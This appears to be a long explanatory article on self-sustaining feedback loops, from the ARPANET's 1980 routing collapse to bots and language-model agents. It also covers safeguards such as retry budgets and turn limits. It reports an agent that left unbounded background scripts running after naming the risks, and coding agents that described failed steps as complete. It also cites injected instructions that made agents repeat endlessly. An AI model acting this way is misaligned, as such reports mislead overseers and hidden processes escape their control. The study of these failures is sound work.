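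The ARPANET's nodes all followed the same rule, whereas the two Wikipedia bots that made conflicting edits to the list of mathematicians followed different ones. Every node applied the rule correctly, and a test with two versions of an update would not have revealed the problem, however many nodes took part.

Three different numbers picked at random from 64 form such a ring about a quarter of the time, so these particular numbers were not especially unlucky. It was unusual, though, for the network to contain three widely separated versions at all.

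Numbers 8 and 40 are exactly half a circle apart, which can't happen with an odd number of values. The ARPANET's comparison treated 40 as newer. This may explain why Motherboard's account describes replacing a "greater than or equal to" comparison with a plain "greater than" as the easiest fix, although Motherboard's stated reason is that the original comparison allowed many messages to share a time stamp. Going by the arithmetic, a strict comparison would have broken the ring, because 40 would no longer have displaced 8. Each node could then have changed version at most twice, from 40 to 44 and from 44 to 8. The network would have settled on wrong information but stopped sending copies. Versions 8, 30 and 50 would still have formed a ring, so this fix alone would not have removed the weakness.

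### Where the extra versions came from

In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000. Changing a single 1 to a 0 turns 44 into 40, and changing another turns 40 into 8. This fits Shore's explanation in *Famous Bugs*, a collection of reports from the early 1980s, that a single IMP had dropped bits.

The accounts disagree about which IMP was faulty. According to Motherboard, it was IMP 29, which connected IMP 50 to the rest of the network and garbled a status message involving it. Perlman writes that the node that issued the updates was itself faulty. The location of the fault made no difference to the loop, because once the three versions had spread, repairing the faulty memory would not have removed them from the other nodes.

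The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 27th* notes that the nodes used an error-detecting code for transmission but not for storage, where this error occurred. Perlman describes the general problem, in which a node verifies an incoming packet, removes the check that protected it on the line, and calculates a new one before sending the packet on. If a bit changes in between, the new check matches the damaged packet and doesn't reveal the error. The next node would detect the damage if the original sender calculated the check and no other node altered it.

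According to Motherboard, the IMPs had a way to detect dropped bits, but operators had turned it off. Most detections were false alarms, and each one meant restarting an IMP by hand.

Shore was unsure whether to call the incident a bug, because a hardware fault started it, but thought it clearly showed a design failure. In the terms used for overloaded services, the dropped bits were the trigger and the circular comparison was the sustaining effect.

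### Why restarting a few nodes failed

The outage lasted four hours according to the Computer History Museum, and nearly four according to Motherboard. Shore reports that processing the three updates used practically all the resources of every IMP.

Motherboard instead describes memory filling up, because the software for deleting old messages couldn't handle several time stamps and the nodes had to store every message. This is harder to reconcile with the rule that nodes keep only the newest version, since each arriving version should overwrite the last. The accounts may describe the same problem, since copies waiting for a busy processor also occupy memory, but Shore's and Perlman's descriptions fit the rule better. The museum also attributes the failure to the deletion of old messages, which makes sense if it means that no version was ever permanently out of date.

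Routing updates had the highest priority, according to Motherboard, so the nodes did not process anything else, including instructions from the operators. Like someone with a full process table, the operators could not fix the system from within it, so people had to attend to the nodes on site.

Restarting a node cleared its memory, but the node then needed information about the rest of the network and accepted the first version that a neighbour sent. The next version replaced it, and the node rejoined the loop. Restarting selected machines had helped with Amazon's DWFM because the backlog was in those machines' own queues, but on the ARPANET any node still running could pass the loop back to a restarted one.

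According to Motherboard, every node had to be shut down and restarted by hand. A contributor to *UUNET issues?*, a discussion among network operators on NANOG, thought that restarting would have worked only if all the nodes had done it at the same time, and remembered that engineers had changed the IMPs' software instead. Perlman writes that the engineers loaded a modified program, designed to quiet the disturbance, onto one node at a time. Once every node had it, they loaded the original program again.

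Perlman's version seems more likely. A node with the modified program could presumably ignore the bad updates its neighbours sent, so the engineers could remove nodes from the loop one by one instead of stopping the whole network at once. Motherboard may have described this procedure simply as a restart, since loading a new program would normally involve one.

Perlman also thought the engineers had been very lucky. There were only hundreds of IMPs, all identical, so one modified program worked on all of them. The people running the network had also designed the method and written the code. In a network with equipment from many manufacturers, somebody would have to obtain each program's source code and find people who understood it well enough to change it, while the network stayed down.

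### Numbering without a circle

A system is self-stabilizing if it returns to correct operation once the faulty parts are gone, whatever they did beforehand. Perlman points out that the ARPANET's first routing method was self-stabilizing, unlike the newer one that failed in 1980. In the older method, nodes exchanged their calculated distances to each destination. The newer method gave every node a full description of the network, but a few bad updates could keep the network from working even after the node that produced them was repaired or disconnected. Perlman observes that a saboteur could exploit this by sending a few packets and leaving before anyone diagnosed the problem.

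Resetting the sequence numbers when they reach a maximum, instead of letting them wrap around, could create a new loop of the same general kind. A node could reset them by flooding the network with a reset message, but Perlman warns that a copy left somewhere in the network could later set off another reset, which would produce more reset messages. There is no guarantee that this would ever stop.

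Perlman preferred sequence numbers with enough bits that they never need to wrap. With 64 bits, a node could send an update every microsecond for more than 400,000 years without running out of numbers. If the numbers never wrap, the highest is always the newest. Each node then replaces a version only with a higher-numbered one, so the versions can't form a ring, however many a fault produces.

Routing methods did not adopt this immediately. *10 papers* (2007), an annotated list of networking papers, credits a 1983 paper by Perlman with identifying the problems in the original method and helping to make it work. That paper still used lollipop-shaped numbering, a straight stretch leading into a circle, which designers later simplified to a straight line. It also proposed that a node receiving an old update should send back the newer one instead of ignoring the old one. A node that has restarted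 and forgotten its count can then learn which number it had reached and continue from there.

Even if the numbers don't wrap around, a fault can give one of a node's updates a number close to the maximum, and the other nodes will then treat that node's later, genuine updates as old. Perlman's design therefore adds a digital signature to each update, so that a node passing it on can't alter the number without the others detecting it. The signature doesn't help if the node that issues the update makes the mistake, but then the damage is limited to information about that node.

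## Social-media bots and language-model agents that keep each other talking

Social-media bots post ordinary sentences in threads where people are also talking, whereas the ARPANET's nodes passed each other numbers. Some bots reply whenever a post contains a particular word, name or command. Their replies are also posts, so another bot may answer them.

### Bots that answer a keyword

Suppose one bot replies to distances in miles by converting them to kilometres, and another does the reverse. If somebody mentions a town 5 miles away, the first bot replies that 5 miles is 8 kilometres, the second replies that 8 kilometres is 5 miles, and that reply triggers the first bot again. Any two keyword bots can loop like this if each one's reply contains something that triggers the other. Bots that quote the post they are answering are especially prone to this, because the quotation repeats the words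 that triggered them.

Each reply causes one more, so the gain is 1. A second miles bot in the thread would raise it to 2, because every reply mentions both units and so both of the other bots would answer it. The same happens with three autoresponders on a mailing list. The loop can't start if the bots ignore each other's posts, and it ends quickly if each bot replies only once per thread. Otherwise it continues until the platform limits their posting or a person steps in.

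The evidence that bots keep each other talking on Reddit, Twitter or Discord is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have counted such chains or measured how long they last, although *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) collected much of the data needed to do so. The study assembled the posting histories of 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified by replying "good bot" or "bad bot", keeping only those with at least ten votes. It sorted them into 18 types, using features that included how often a bot answers posts containing its name or a command, and how many words its replies share with the posts they answer. Both features would help to predict which bots could loop.

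But the researchers, who include Milena Tsvetkova of the 2017 Wikipedia study, measured how much each pair of bots posted in the same subreddits (Reddit's topical communities) and did not examine direct replies between them. If one bot posted 1,000 times in a subreddit in a year and another posted 10 times, that subreddit adds 10 to the pair's score. The total is a rough upper limit on how often the two could have interacted, but a pair with a high score may never have replied to each other. The histories include the post that each comment answered, so somebody could use them to look for reply chains.

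The sample over-represents helpful, long-lived bots, because covert ones often delete their accounts before they receive ten votes. Most of the analyses also leave out AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation bot, although it is the bot that other bots on Reddit are most likely to encounter. It has commented more than 600 million times since July 2015.

Some Reddit bots were designed to talk to each other. They ran on GPT-2, an early language model, which their owners had trained on posts from particular subreddits. Sun and colleagues found that these bots posted most around the end of 2020 and the start of 2021. In 2021, three communities of them imitated everyday discussion among Reddit users. By 2024 the GPT-2 communities had largely dissolved, and the only one that had grown also had human participants. Such a conversation can continue indefinitely, but only while someone keeps the bots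 running, and that person presumably loses interest at some point.

### What changes with a language model

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and acts again on the results. Many agents can now send messages to each other. Moltbook, a social platform restricted to agents, had 2.6 million of them registered within weeks of opening, according to *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. The study examines what goes wrong when agents run continuously among people and other agents. Its agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, files and a scheduler.

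A keyword bot always gives the same reply to the same message, but an agent's reply also depends on the conversation so far and partly on chance. Simple programs that always answer each other eventually repeat themselves. Agents rarely do, because the conversation they respond to keeps growing and they rarely receive the same input twice. Their exchange can move from topic to topic for as long as it lasts, so a safeguard that looks for repeated messages would not detect it.

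Because replies vary, an exchange can also end without a stopping rule. One agent may write something that needs no answer, and the other may not reply. This can happen only if the software allows an agent not to reply. In another of the study's cases, an agent named Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to mute a conversation or halt its own processing. Two agents without those controls could keep replying to each other's farewells.

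OpenClaw stores an agent's instructions and long-term memory in files that the agent can edit, and includes them in the model's input on every turn. An agent that has written "continue the discussion with Flux" in these files could therefore resume the exchange after a restart, whereas restarting a machine clears a fork bomb.

Scheduling matters most for how long a loop can last. By default, OpenClaw sends its agents a prompt, called a heartbeat, every 30 minutes, telling them to work through a checklist. If nothing needs doing, the agent returns a fixed phrase that the software discards. An agent can also set up cron jobs, which run at times it chooses. Suppose each exchange between two agents has a gain of 0.9, so that an opening message leads to nine more on average. Because the gain is below 1, each conversation eventually ends, but if a heartbeat opens a new one every half hour, the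 pair will still produce about 480 messages a day.

The study's agents rarely used these options on their own. They mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act independently, and they seldom created cron jobs unless told to.

### An agent that answered the same emails again

In one early problem, a single agent repeatedly replied to emails it had already answered. Its owner had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, but the instruction included no way to mark an email as dealt with, so every check turned up the same messages. The researchers first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, but eventually restricted it to unread emails. More than forty years earlier, the vacation program of 4.2BSD had kept a record of the people it had answered.

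This was closer to polling than to a self-sustaining loop, because a timer or a person, not the agent's replies, started each check. If the sender had been an autoresponder, each repeated reply could have triggered a new email for the agent to answer.

### Four attempts to start a loop

Shapira and colleagues became interested in loops because of a false alarm. Two agents on the chat service Discord seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The Wikipedia revert logs were similarly misleading, since people's decisions about article titles appeared there as fights between bots.

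The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Someone who did not own the two agents, Ash and Flux, gave them four tasks through Discord. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Task | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the file system until nothing changes | Ash found one changed file and checked again at growing intervals | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
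| Write the time of the last check into a file, and watch that file | Ash started two background scripts, one to write and one to watch | The scripts had no stopping condition |
| Compare notes on recent projects | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux | Flux ended the conversation after about six minutes |
| Answer each of the other agent's messages with thoughts and a question | Ash and Flux exchanged messages and began a joint project | The agents stopped their own cron jobs after about an hour |

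The second task could trap the agent in a loop, because each check would change the file that the agent was supposed to watch. Ash avoided endless model calls by handing the work to ordinary scripts, and reported that the setup was complete. The person then asked what would happen with ten files. Ash correctly named the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

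If the scripts ran on timers, they were not a self-sustaining loop, since neither needed the other's output to continue. They may still be more troublesome than the Discord conversation, which anyone in the channel can see, because a background script can run for months without the server's owner knowing it exists.

In the third task, Flux mistook its own posts for messages from another instance of itself because Discord labeled them with Flux's user ID. It posted its source code in the channel to compare the two instances. Flux eventually worked out the mistake and stopped, whereas RIPE NCC's out-of-office responder, which had also answered its own notices, could only reply again. Ash correctly diagnosed Flux's problem while it was happening but did not step in.

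Only the fourth task produced a loop between two agents, and a person had asked for it. The agents were instructed to answer every message and add a question, so each message led to one reply, a gain of 1. Nobody had told them when to stop or what to work on, and they chose to design a protocol for coordinating with each other, which they wrote up as a skill (a reusable set of instructions). Each step of the project gave the other agent something new to comment on. Flux also created a cron job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

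After about an hour, the agents stopped their cron jobs without being told to, which no email responder or Wikipedia bot could have done. But one exchange between two agents on the same model is too little evidence to count on this happening again. Cron jobs had also been failing often until the researchers upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, two days after the exchange, so the same experiment might have gone differently that week.

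### One hour or nine days

Another version of the paper, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), describes the same relay as lasting at least nine days and using about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The two durations differ by a factor of more than 200.

The shorter duration is more credible. The account that gives it dates the exchange to 8 February and links to the raw logs. The nine-day account is not quite consistent, since it says in one place that the conversation is still going on and in another that it lasted until the owner intervened. Its count of 60,000 tokens also fits a short exchange better. Over nine days, that is about 280 tokens an hour, or perhaps 200 words, which is very little for two agents instructed to answer every message. Over a single hour, it is 1,000 tokens a minute, which is plausible for two busy agents.

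The corrected account, in which the agents ended the loop themselves after an hour, suggests that a language model sometimes stops even when its instructions don't say when to. Had the loop run for nine days until an owner broke it, as in the earlier version, it would have shown that agents can keep each other going much as autoresponders do. The correction doesn't change the account of the scripts.

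The researchers set out to show that such failures can occur and did not estimate how often they do. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people access to an agent's communication channels. As other evidence of looping, they cite a study by Cemri and colleagues that found circular exchanges across seven multi-agent frameworks, and work by Zhang and colleagues in which instructions planted in text an agent reads caused endless repetition more than 80 per cent of the time. Attacks caused those repetitions, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents loop by accident.

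### The $47,000 conversation

People often cite an unconfirmed story about a much more expensive loop as a warning. Two agents supposedly talked to each other for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed.

*The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story of the $47,000 agent to a Medium post, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, and Goryachev both name the engineer who shared the story as Teja Kusireddy. Goryachev dates the Tech Startups report to 14 November.

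ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the account in detail and attributes it to the company GetOnStack, which had built a four-agent system to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification, and neither had the context or logic to end the exchange. GetOnStack was developing a platform for running such agents safely, and ZenML cautions that the account also promotes that platform.

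The weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 less than the $47,000 total. According to okodi, the total includes infrastructure and computing costs that the original report did not itemise, but *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes the entire $47,000 as spending on language models.

The phrase "$47,000 in eleven days" also seems to combine two separate facts. The $47,000 was the cost of four weeks, and the loop ran for eleven days. If the loop ran until the end of the fourth week, it began in the third, after the weekly bill had already risen sevenfold, so something else must have driven the early increase. One possible cause, which GetOnStack lists among its failures, is agents that loaded a full set of documentation with every request. They used 45,000 tokens per request instead of 1,000, and cost $1,350 a day instead of $30.

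The story has gained detail as others repeated it. okodi names the agents and describes an analysis agent and a verification agent that kept sending work back to each other, but says that the names are illustrative and the description is based on how such systems typically fail. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops*, which lists okodi's article among its sources, presents an Analyzer and a Verifier as fact. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* tells the story in the first person, as if it had happened to the writers.

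Anyone who looks up the story will therefore find several accounts that appear independent. PolicyLayer noticed that they seem to share one original author, and rated the incident only partly verified because it found no conventional post-mortem and no named company that had lost the money. PolicyLayer offers software that limits what agents can do, and okodi was building a tool for monitoring them, so both had a commercial reason to repeat the story.

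There is even less evidence for another expensive case. freeCodeCamp reports that a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. Such a wide range suggests that somebody estimated the cost instead of taking it from a bill. The hour-long exchange between Ash and Flux cost far less than either case but is much better documented.

### Looking for loops in the code

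In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the code of 6,549 agent projects would allow an endless loop. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps, with no effective condition for ending it. They count a project as faulty if its code permits such a loop, whether or not the loop has ever run.

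Their main example comes from an open-source project called bisheng, in code that connects to Moonshot's models.

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model returns a message and a finish reason, a label that indicates why it stopped writing. The label "tool_calls" means that it is requesting a tool.
3. If the tool is a web search, the program adds the model's request and a tool message to the conversation.
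4. Because the label was "tool_calls", the program sends the longer conversation back to the model.

The loop ends when the model returns a different label. The break statement in the code only stops the program from going through the current list of tool requests. If the model asks for a tool other than the web search, the program apparently sends the same conversation again with nothing added.

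How long such a loop lasts depends on the model. If each call leads to another with probability p, the gain is p. Unless p is very close to 1, most runs end on their own fairly soon, so a developer who tested the code a few times would see nothing wrong.

Repeated calls are dangerous because they are not independent. LiteRAG, another project in the study, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the program can read the answer. If one answer in ten is unreadable by chance, a second attempt usually succeeds. But if something in the user's question makes the answer unreadable, the next attempt will probably fail for the same reason, so the gain is close to 1. Retries against an overloaded database have the same problem.

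A virtual assistant published by the chip maker Nvidia handles empty answers in a similar way. It adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

The cost rises faster than the number of calls because the model has to process the whole conversation each time. Suppose a conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 500 with every call. Ten calls process 32,500 tokens, and a hundred process 2,575,000, which is 79 times as many. If the model can accept at most 200,000 tokens at once, the loop will fail after about 400 calls, by which point it will have processed about 40 million tokens. If a program trims old messages to save space, this limit won't stop the loop.

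### Sixty-eight faults

Hou and colleagues wrote a program, IAL-Scan, that reads Python code without running it. It identifies loops, model calls, tool calls, data that grows from one round to the next, and limits. It joins these into a graph, looks for paths that lead back to an expensive step, and checks whether a limit applies to each path. The program found 340 candidates in 264 projects, which a language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, or 0.7 per cent of all the projects scanned.

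| Type of fault | Faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error, without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls, without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents, without a limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step, without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | 2 |
| Agents that run, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 | 4 |

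The conversations in the third row most resemble two autoresponders replying to each other, but they make up only a fifth of the faults. Retries are the largest group, and they were also the most common sustaining effect in the outages that Huang and colleagues collected. A single agent can get stuck in a loop if a few lines of code always call its model again.

### Limits that miss the loop

Most of the frameworks in the study provide some kind of limit, and LangChain's documentation warns that disabling its limit may cause an infinite loop. The study found faults in projects using each of the eight frameworks.

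| Framework | Limit | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | recursion_limit | 23 |
| AutoGen | max_turns and other termination conditions | 22 |
| LangChain | max_iterations | 5 |
| CrewAI | max_iter | 4 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | max_turns | 4 |
| LlamaIndex, Google ADK and Semantic Kernel | Various | 10 |

These counts depend partly on how many projects use each framework, so they can't be used to rank the frameworks by safety. In LangGraph and AutoGen, developers often create loops by connecting components. These loops aren't visible in the code itself, which may make them easier to overlook.

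A limit stops a loop only if it counts the step that repeats. The loop in bisheng runs inside a wrapper, a layer of code that LangChain treats as the model. If an agent built on this wrapper had max_iterations set to 10, LangChain would count the wrapper's hundreds of calls as one, because the wrapper had not yet returned an answer. The limit would therefore never take effect.

Hou and colleagues describe a similar gap when one agent checks another's work. Suppose the working agent is limited to ten turns per run, and an evaluator restarts it each time it rejects the result. The count resets with each run, so after fifty rejections the agent has taken up to 500 turns without exceeding its limit. The Internet Protocol's packet counter doesn't stop loops between two servers for the same reason, since the count restarts with each new packet.

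The researchers also do not accept an exit as a limit if it depends on what the model writes. For example, an agent may stop when it produces the word "finished". It usually produces the word, but nothing guarantees that it will. The researchers found this reliance on the model in 26 of the 68 faults.

Tracing which limit covers which path is hard even for a tool built to do it. In the six findings that the researchers rejected, a working limit existed where IAL-Scan couldn't connect it to the loop. One project relied on a framework's default of three iterations, and two others counted steps outside the loop.

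### What the count leaves out

The figure of 0.7 per cent is probably too low. Hou and colleagues looked for faults that IAL-Scan had missed by running a coding agent and a plain language model on the same code. They examined 239 places that only these tools had flagged and found seven real faults. But this check covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so the number of faults in the other 6,285 is unknown.

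The language model that filtered the candidates is another weak point. In three runs with identical settings, the alerts included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults. The paper counts all the other candidates as false alarms, but it describes a manual review only for the 74 that passed the filter and for the alerts from the other tools.

IAL-Scan handles only Python projects built with the eight frameworks, and the study sampled only public ones with at least one star on the code-hosting site GitHub. This excluded companies' private systems, such as the one in the $47,000 story. The tool also can't detect an agent that keeps working within its rules but makes no progress. It might have missed Ash and Flux's relay too, because that loop came from an instruction in a chat and not from the code.

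The researchers confirmed the faults by reading code, whereas Pan and colleagues had sent live traffic between pairs of servers to test whether they looped. We therefore know that 47 projects could loop, but not whether any of them has. Hou and colleagues cite complaints from developers as evidence that loops do occur in use. One complaint from 2026 is titled "Agent infinite looping until recursion limit error is hit", so the limit evidently stopped that loop.

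## How loops are stopped, and why safeguards miss them

Turn limits in agent frameworks are a recent addition to a long list of safeguards against loops. A safeguard can either lower a loop's gain below 1, so that the loop dies out, or stop the loop after a set number of steps. The loops it misses depend largely on whether it is built into the messages, the programs that answer them, or the system around those programs, or is left to people watching from outside.

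### In the message

Every internet packet carries a one-byte hop limit that each router lowers by one, so a packet can pass through at most 255 routers. But a packet caught in a loop can still do harm before it expires. Pan and colleagues cite work by Nosyk and others on censorship devices that sit on a routing loop and answer the same DNS query each time it passes.

The hop limit doesn't stop a loop between two servers that answer each other, because each reply is a new packet with a full counter. The limit would stop the loop only if each server copied the remaining count into its reply.

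AWS does something similar in Lambda, a service that runs a customer's function whenever a certain event occurs. A function that writes to the same queue that triggers it will run again and again. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that each event carries a count of how many times its chain of events has already run the function. Lambda stops the chain after about 16 runs.

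The count works only if every step of the loop passes it on. Lambda functions and several of AWS's queue, storage and notification services do, but the database service DynamoDB does not, so Lambda can't detect a loop that runs through DynamoDB. It also can't detect loops in functions built with older versions of AWS's client software. And a count carried in messages limits the number of generations but not the number of messages. If each run triggered two more, 16 generations would add up to 65,535 runs.

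Instead of a count, automatic email can carry a header field that marks it as automatic. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standard known as RFC 3834, defines this field, called Auto-Submitted. A holiday notice should have the value "auto-replied", and a message sent by a timer should have "auto-generated". The field adds one line of text, but it stops a loop only if the program that receives the message checks for it.

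### In the programs that answer

Most of RFC 3834 consists of rules for the responders themselves.

| Rule for a holiday responder | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Ignore any message marked as automatic | Answering another responder that marks its notices |
| Send the same sender the same notice only once in seven days | Repeated notices to one address |
| Answer only if the owner's address is among the listed recipients | Answering messages addressed to a mailing list |
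| Reply to the return address, not to the "Reply-To" address | Sending notices to a whole list |
| Leave the notice's own return address empty | Giving other programs an address to answer |

The seven-day rule, like the record kept by 4.2BSD's vacation program, brings the gain to zero even if only one of the two responders follows it. Moore also recommends sending each automatic response to only one recipient, so that one message doesn't turn into several. The rules have little downside, though someone who writes twice in a week may not get a second notice.

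These rules fail when programs don't follow them, and most are recommendations, not requirements. RIPE NCC's responder answered its own notices 477 times in 2022, eighteen years after the standard appeared, although several of the rules should have prevented it. Keeping a record of past senders also fails if the sender's address keeps changing. If a support system gives every ticket its own return address, a responder will treat each ticket as a message from a new sender.

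Programs that retry failed requests need different rules, because they can't stop after one attempt. The usual advice is to wait before retrying and to double the wait after each failure, which engineers call exponential backoff. They also add a random amount to each wait, called jitter, so that programs that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once. Doubling soon produces very long waits, so most programs cap them. The Amazon Builders' Library points out that all the programs then retry constantly at the capped rate, and recommends limiting the number of retries as well.

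Waiting lengthens the time between generations but doesn't by itself change the gain. Brooker (2022) argues in *What is Backoff For?* that waiting helps in a long overload only if it reduces the total work. A few workers that each finish one request before starting the next will send fewer requests if they wait longer. But if a million customers each visit a site once a day, longer waits don't reduce the number of requests, because a new visitor doesn't know that others are already waiting.

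The database that can answer 300 queries a second receives 280 new ones each second and has a backlog of 2,800 after a network fault. Suppose the application waits a minute before its one retry. For about 50 seconds the database receives only new queries, and the backlog shrinks to about 1,800. Answering those would still take six seconds, so every query continues to time out. The delayed retries then arrive on top of the new queries and raise the load to 560 a second, the same as without the wait.

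### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits retries to a share of a program's requests. If a program sends 1,000 new requests and may retry at most 10 per cent of them, it adds at most 100 retries, or an average of 0.1 per request, even if every request fails. Without a budget, a program that tries every failing request three times would add 2,000 retries, or two per request.

*Handling Overload*, another chapter of Google's handbook, describes using both limits together. A limit of three attempts per request would, on its own, let traffic nearly triple, but adding a 10 per cent retry budget for each client holds it to about 1.1 times its normal level. (Google counts retries as a share of all requests, retries included, which strictly allows 111 retries for every 1,000 new requests.) The difference is larger when several layers retry. If each of five layers makes up to three attempts, the load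 on the last can grow by a factor of 3^5, or 243, whereas a 10 per cent budget at each layer holds the factor to 1.1^5, or about 1.6.

Ghadge (2024), in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, works through an even lower cap of 2 per cent. Applied to the database with 280 new queries a second, the caps have these effects:

| Retries allowed | Total load per second | Change in backlog per second | Recovery certain below |
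|---|---|---|---|
| One for every query | 560 | +260 | 150 queries |
| 20% | 336 | +36 | 250 |
| 10% | 308 | +8 | 273 |
| 5% | 294 | −6 | 286 |
| 2% | 286 | −14 | 294 |

With a 10 per cent budget, this database would not quite recover by itself, but an operator would have to turn away only about 3 per cent of users instead of almost half. With a 5 per cent budget, it would clear the backlog by itself in about eight minutes.

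Under a retry budget, some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated 100 clients calling a service that fails at random. At low failure rates, a budget worked almost as well as allowing three retries for every request. At higher rates, clients had to give up on more requests.

Budgets work less well with many small clients. Each client in Brooker's simulation started with a full allowance, and when he split the same traffic among 1,000 clients instead of 10, they used up their allowances too slowly for the budget to have much effect. Some budgets also guarantee a minimum number of retries. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) gives the default in Finagle, Twitter's software for calls between services, as 20 per cent of requests plus at least 10 retries a second. A client that sends only 10 requests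 a second may therefore make 12 retries a second, and a thousand such clients could more than double the load on a server.

According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, AWS's client software now has a retry quota by default. Each retry uses up tokens, and successful requests replenish them. This works well in an overload where almost every request fails, because the tokens run out and retries nearly stop.

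### In the surrounding system

An operating system can limit how many processes each user may run. With a quota of 500 on a machine with 32,768 process slots, a fork bomb reaches the limit during its ninth doubling and leaves more than 32,000 slots free. The loop continues, but an administrator can still start the commands needed to kill the copies. The quota may also block users who legitimately need many processes. On Linux, the usual per-user limit doesn't apply to the administrator's account, root, so programs that run as root need a separate limit.

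The effect of a rate limit depends on whether the system delays or discards excess messages. Delaying them only slows the loop, but discarding them lowers its gain. A loop with one message at a time ends when that message is discarded. The limit has to be high enough for ordinary use, so slow loops don't reach it. Mathbot and FrescoBot, for example, reverted each other every few weeks, too slowly for any sensible rate limit to affect them.

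A circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. It counts recent failures, and once they exceed a threshold, it immediately returns an error instead of passing calls on. While it blocks calls, retries can't add to the service's load.

*Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) gives an example in which a circuit breaker makes matters worse. A database divides its records alphabetically among three servers, and a convention for people named Aaron overloads the one for A to H. The breaker doesn't help the overloaded server unless it trips, and then Jane and Tracy lose service too, although their servers are fine. Ghadge notes that breakers can also prolong an outage because they turn away all requests even if the failing service could handle some. In Brooker's simulation, breakers tripped too early when many small clients each measured the service's health from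 only a few requests.

Spending limits are meant to stop a loop whatever its cause. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending by agents, drawn from the public records of 21 software projects. The most severe case cost one user about $2,150, far less than the $47,000 in the unconfirmed story of the two agents. Khan searched specifically for such cases, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

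Many of these limits take effect late. A budget alert or software cutoff typically adds up the cost after each call, so the user has already paid for the call that crossed the limit. The excess may be small with a single agent, but if $10 remains and five agents check the budget at the same moment, each may treat the whole $10 as available. When Khan reproduced this error, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, but they overspent in none when they had to use a counter one at a time.

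To refuse a call before paying for it, a program has to estimate the cost. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost, so it may refuse calls the budget could cover. The method is also unreliable for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output doesn't limit.

A per-session limit doesn't stop a loop that opens new sessions, much as a turn limit doesn't stop an agent that an evaluator keeps restarting. Suppose a company allows $5 per session, and an agent that reaches the limit hands its unfinished task to a new session. After a thousand sessions, the task has cost $5,000, though no session has exceeded its limit.

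A budget attached to the whole task would stop this loop if every new session draws on it. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks supply such budgets by default and pass them along the entire feedback path. This is harder when the path crosses organisational boundaries. Khan points out that a cap within one process doesn't extend to others, and that AWS's session budgets can't cover spending at another provider.

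### From outside

If no limit stops a loop, somebody has to notice it. People usually notice the consequences first, such as a full mailbox, a large bill or an absurd price.

Monitoring often misses loops because it checks for failed steps, and every step of a loop may succeed. When two holiday responders answer each other, the mail servers record a series of successful deliveries. Cyberbot II labelled its harmful edits as rescued sources. The problem is the sequence, which isn't visible in any single record. Comparing a system's workload with the demand from outside is more likely to reveal a loop. If users send 280 queries a second and the database receives 560, the system is producing half the load.

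Success reports are even less useful if an agent writes them about its own work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examined coding agents that had to keep building on their own code. In their final reports, the agents described 52 per cent of the steps they failed as complete and mentioned no shortcomings. Steps reported this way failed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent of all steps. These failures weren't loops, but a supervisor relying on such reports would also have trouble spotting a loop.

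Alarms can also arrive late. After Lambda stops a loop, the email about it may take up to three and a half hours, although AWS's activity metrics show the stop immediately. For loops that Lambda can't detect, AWS recommends alarms for unusual activity or spending, which help only if someone responds.

Automation sometimes removes the reason for anyone to investigate a problem. When a service slows down because something it depends on is failing, it may automatically start more servers, which then send more requests to the failing part. Ghadge suggests allowing only a small automatic increase and then alerting a person.

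### Accidents that no part foresees

Safeguards for individual parts don't guarantee that the whole system is safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a general version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

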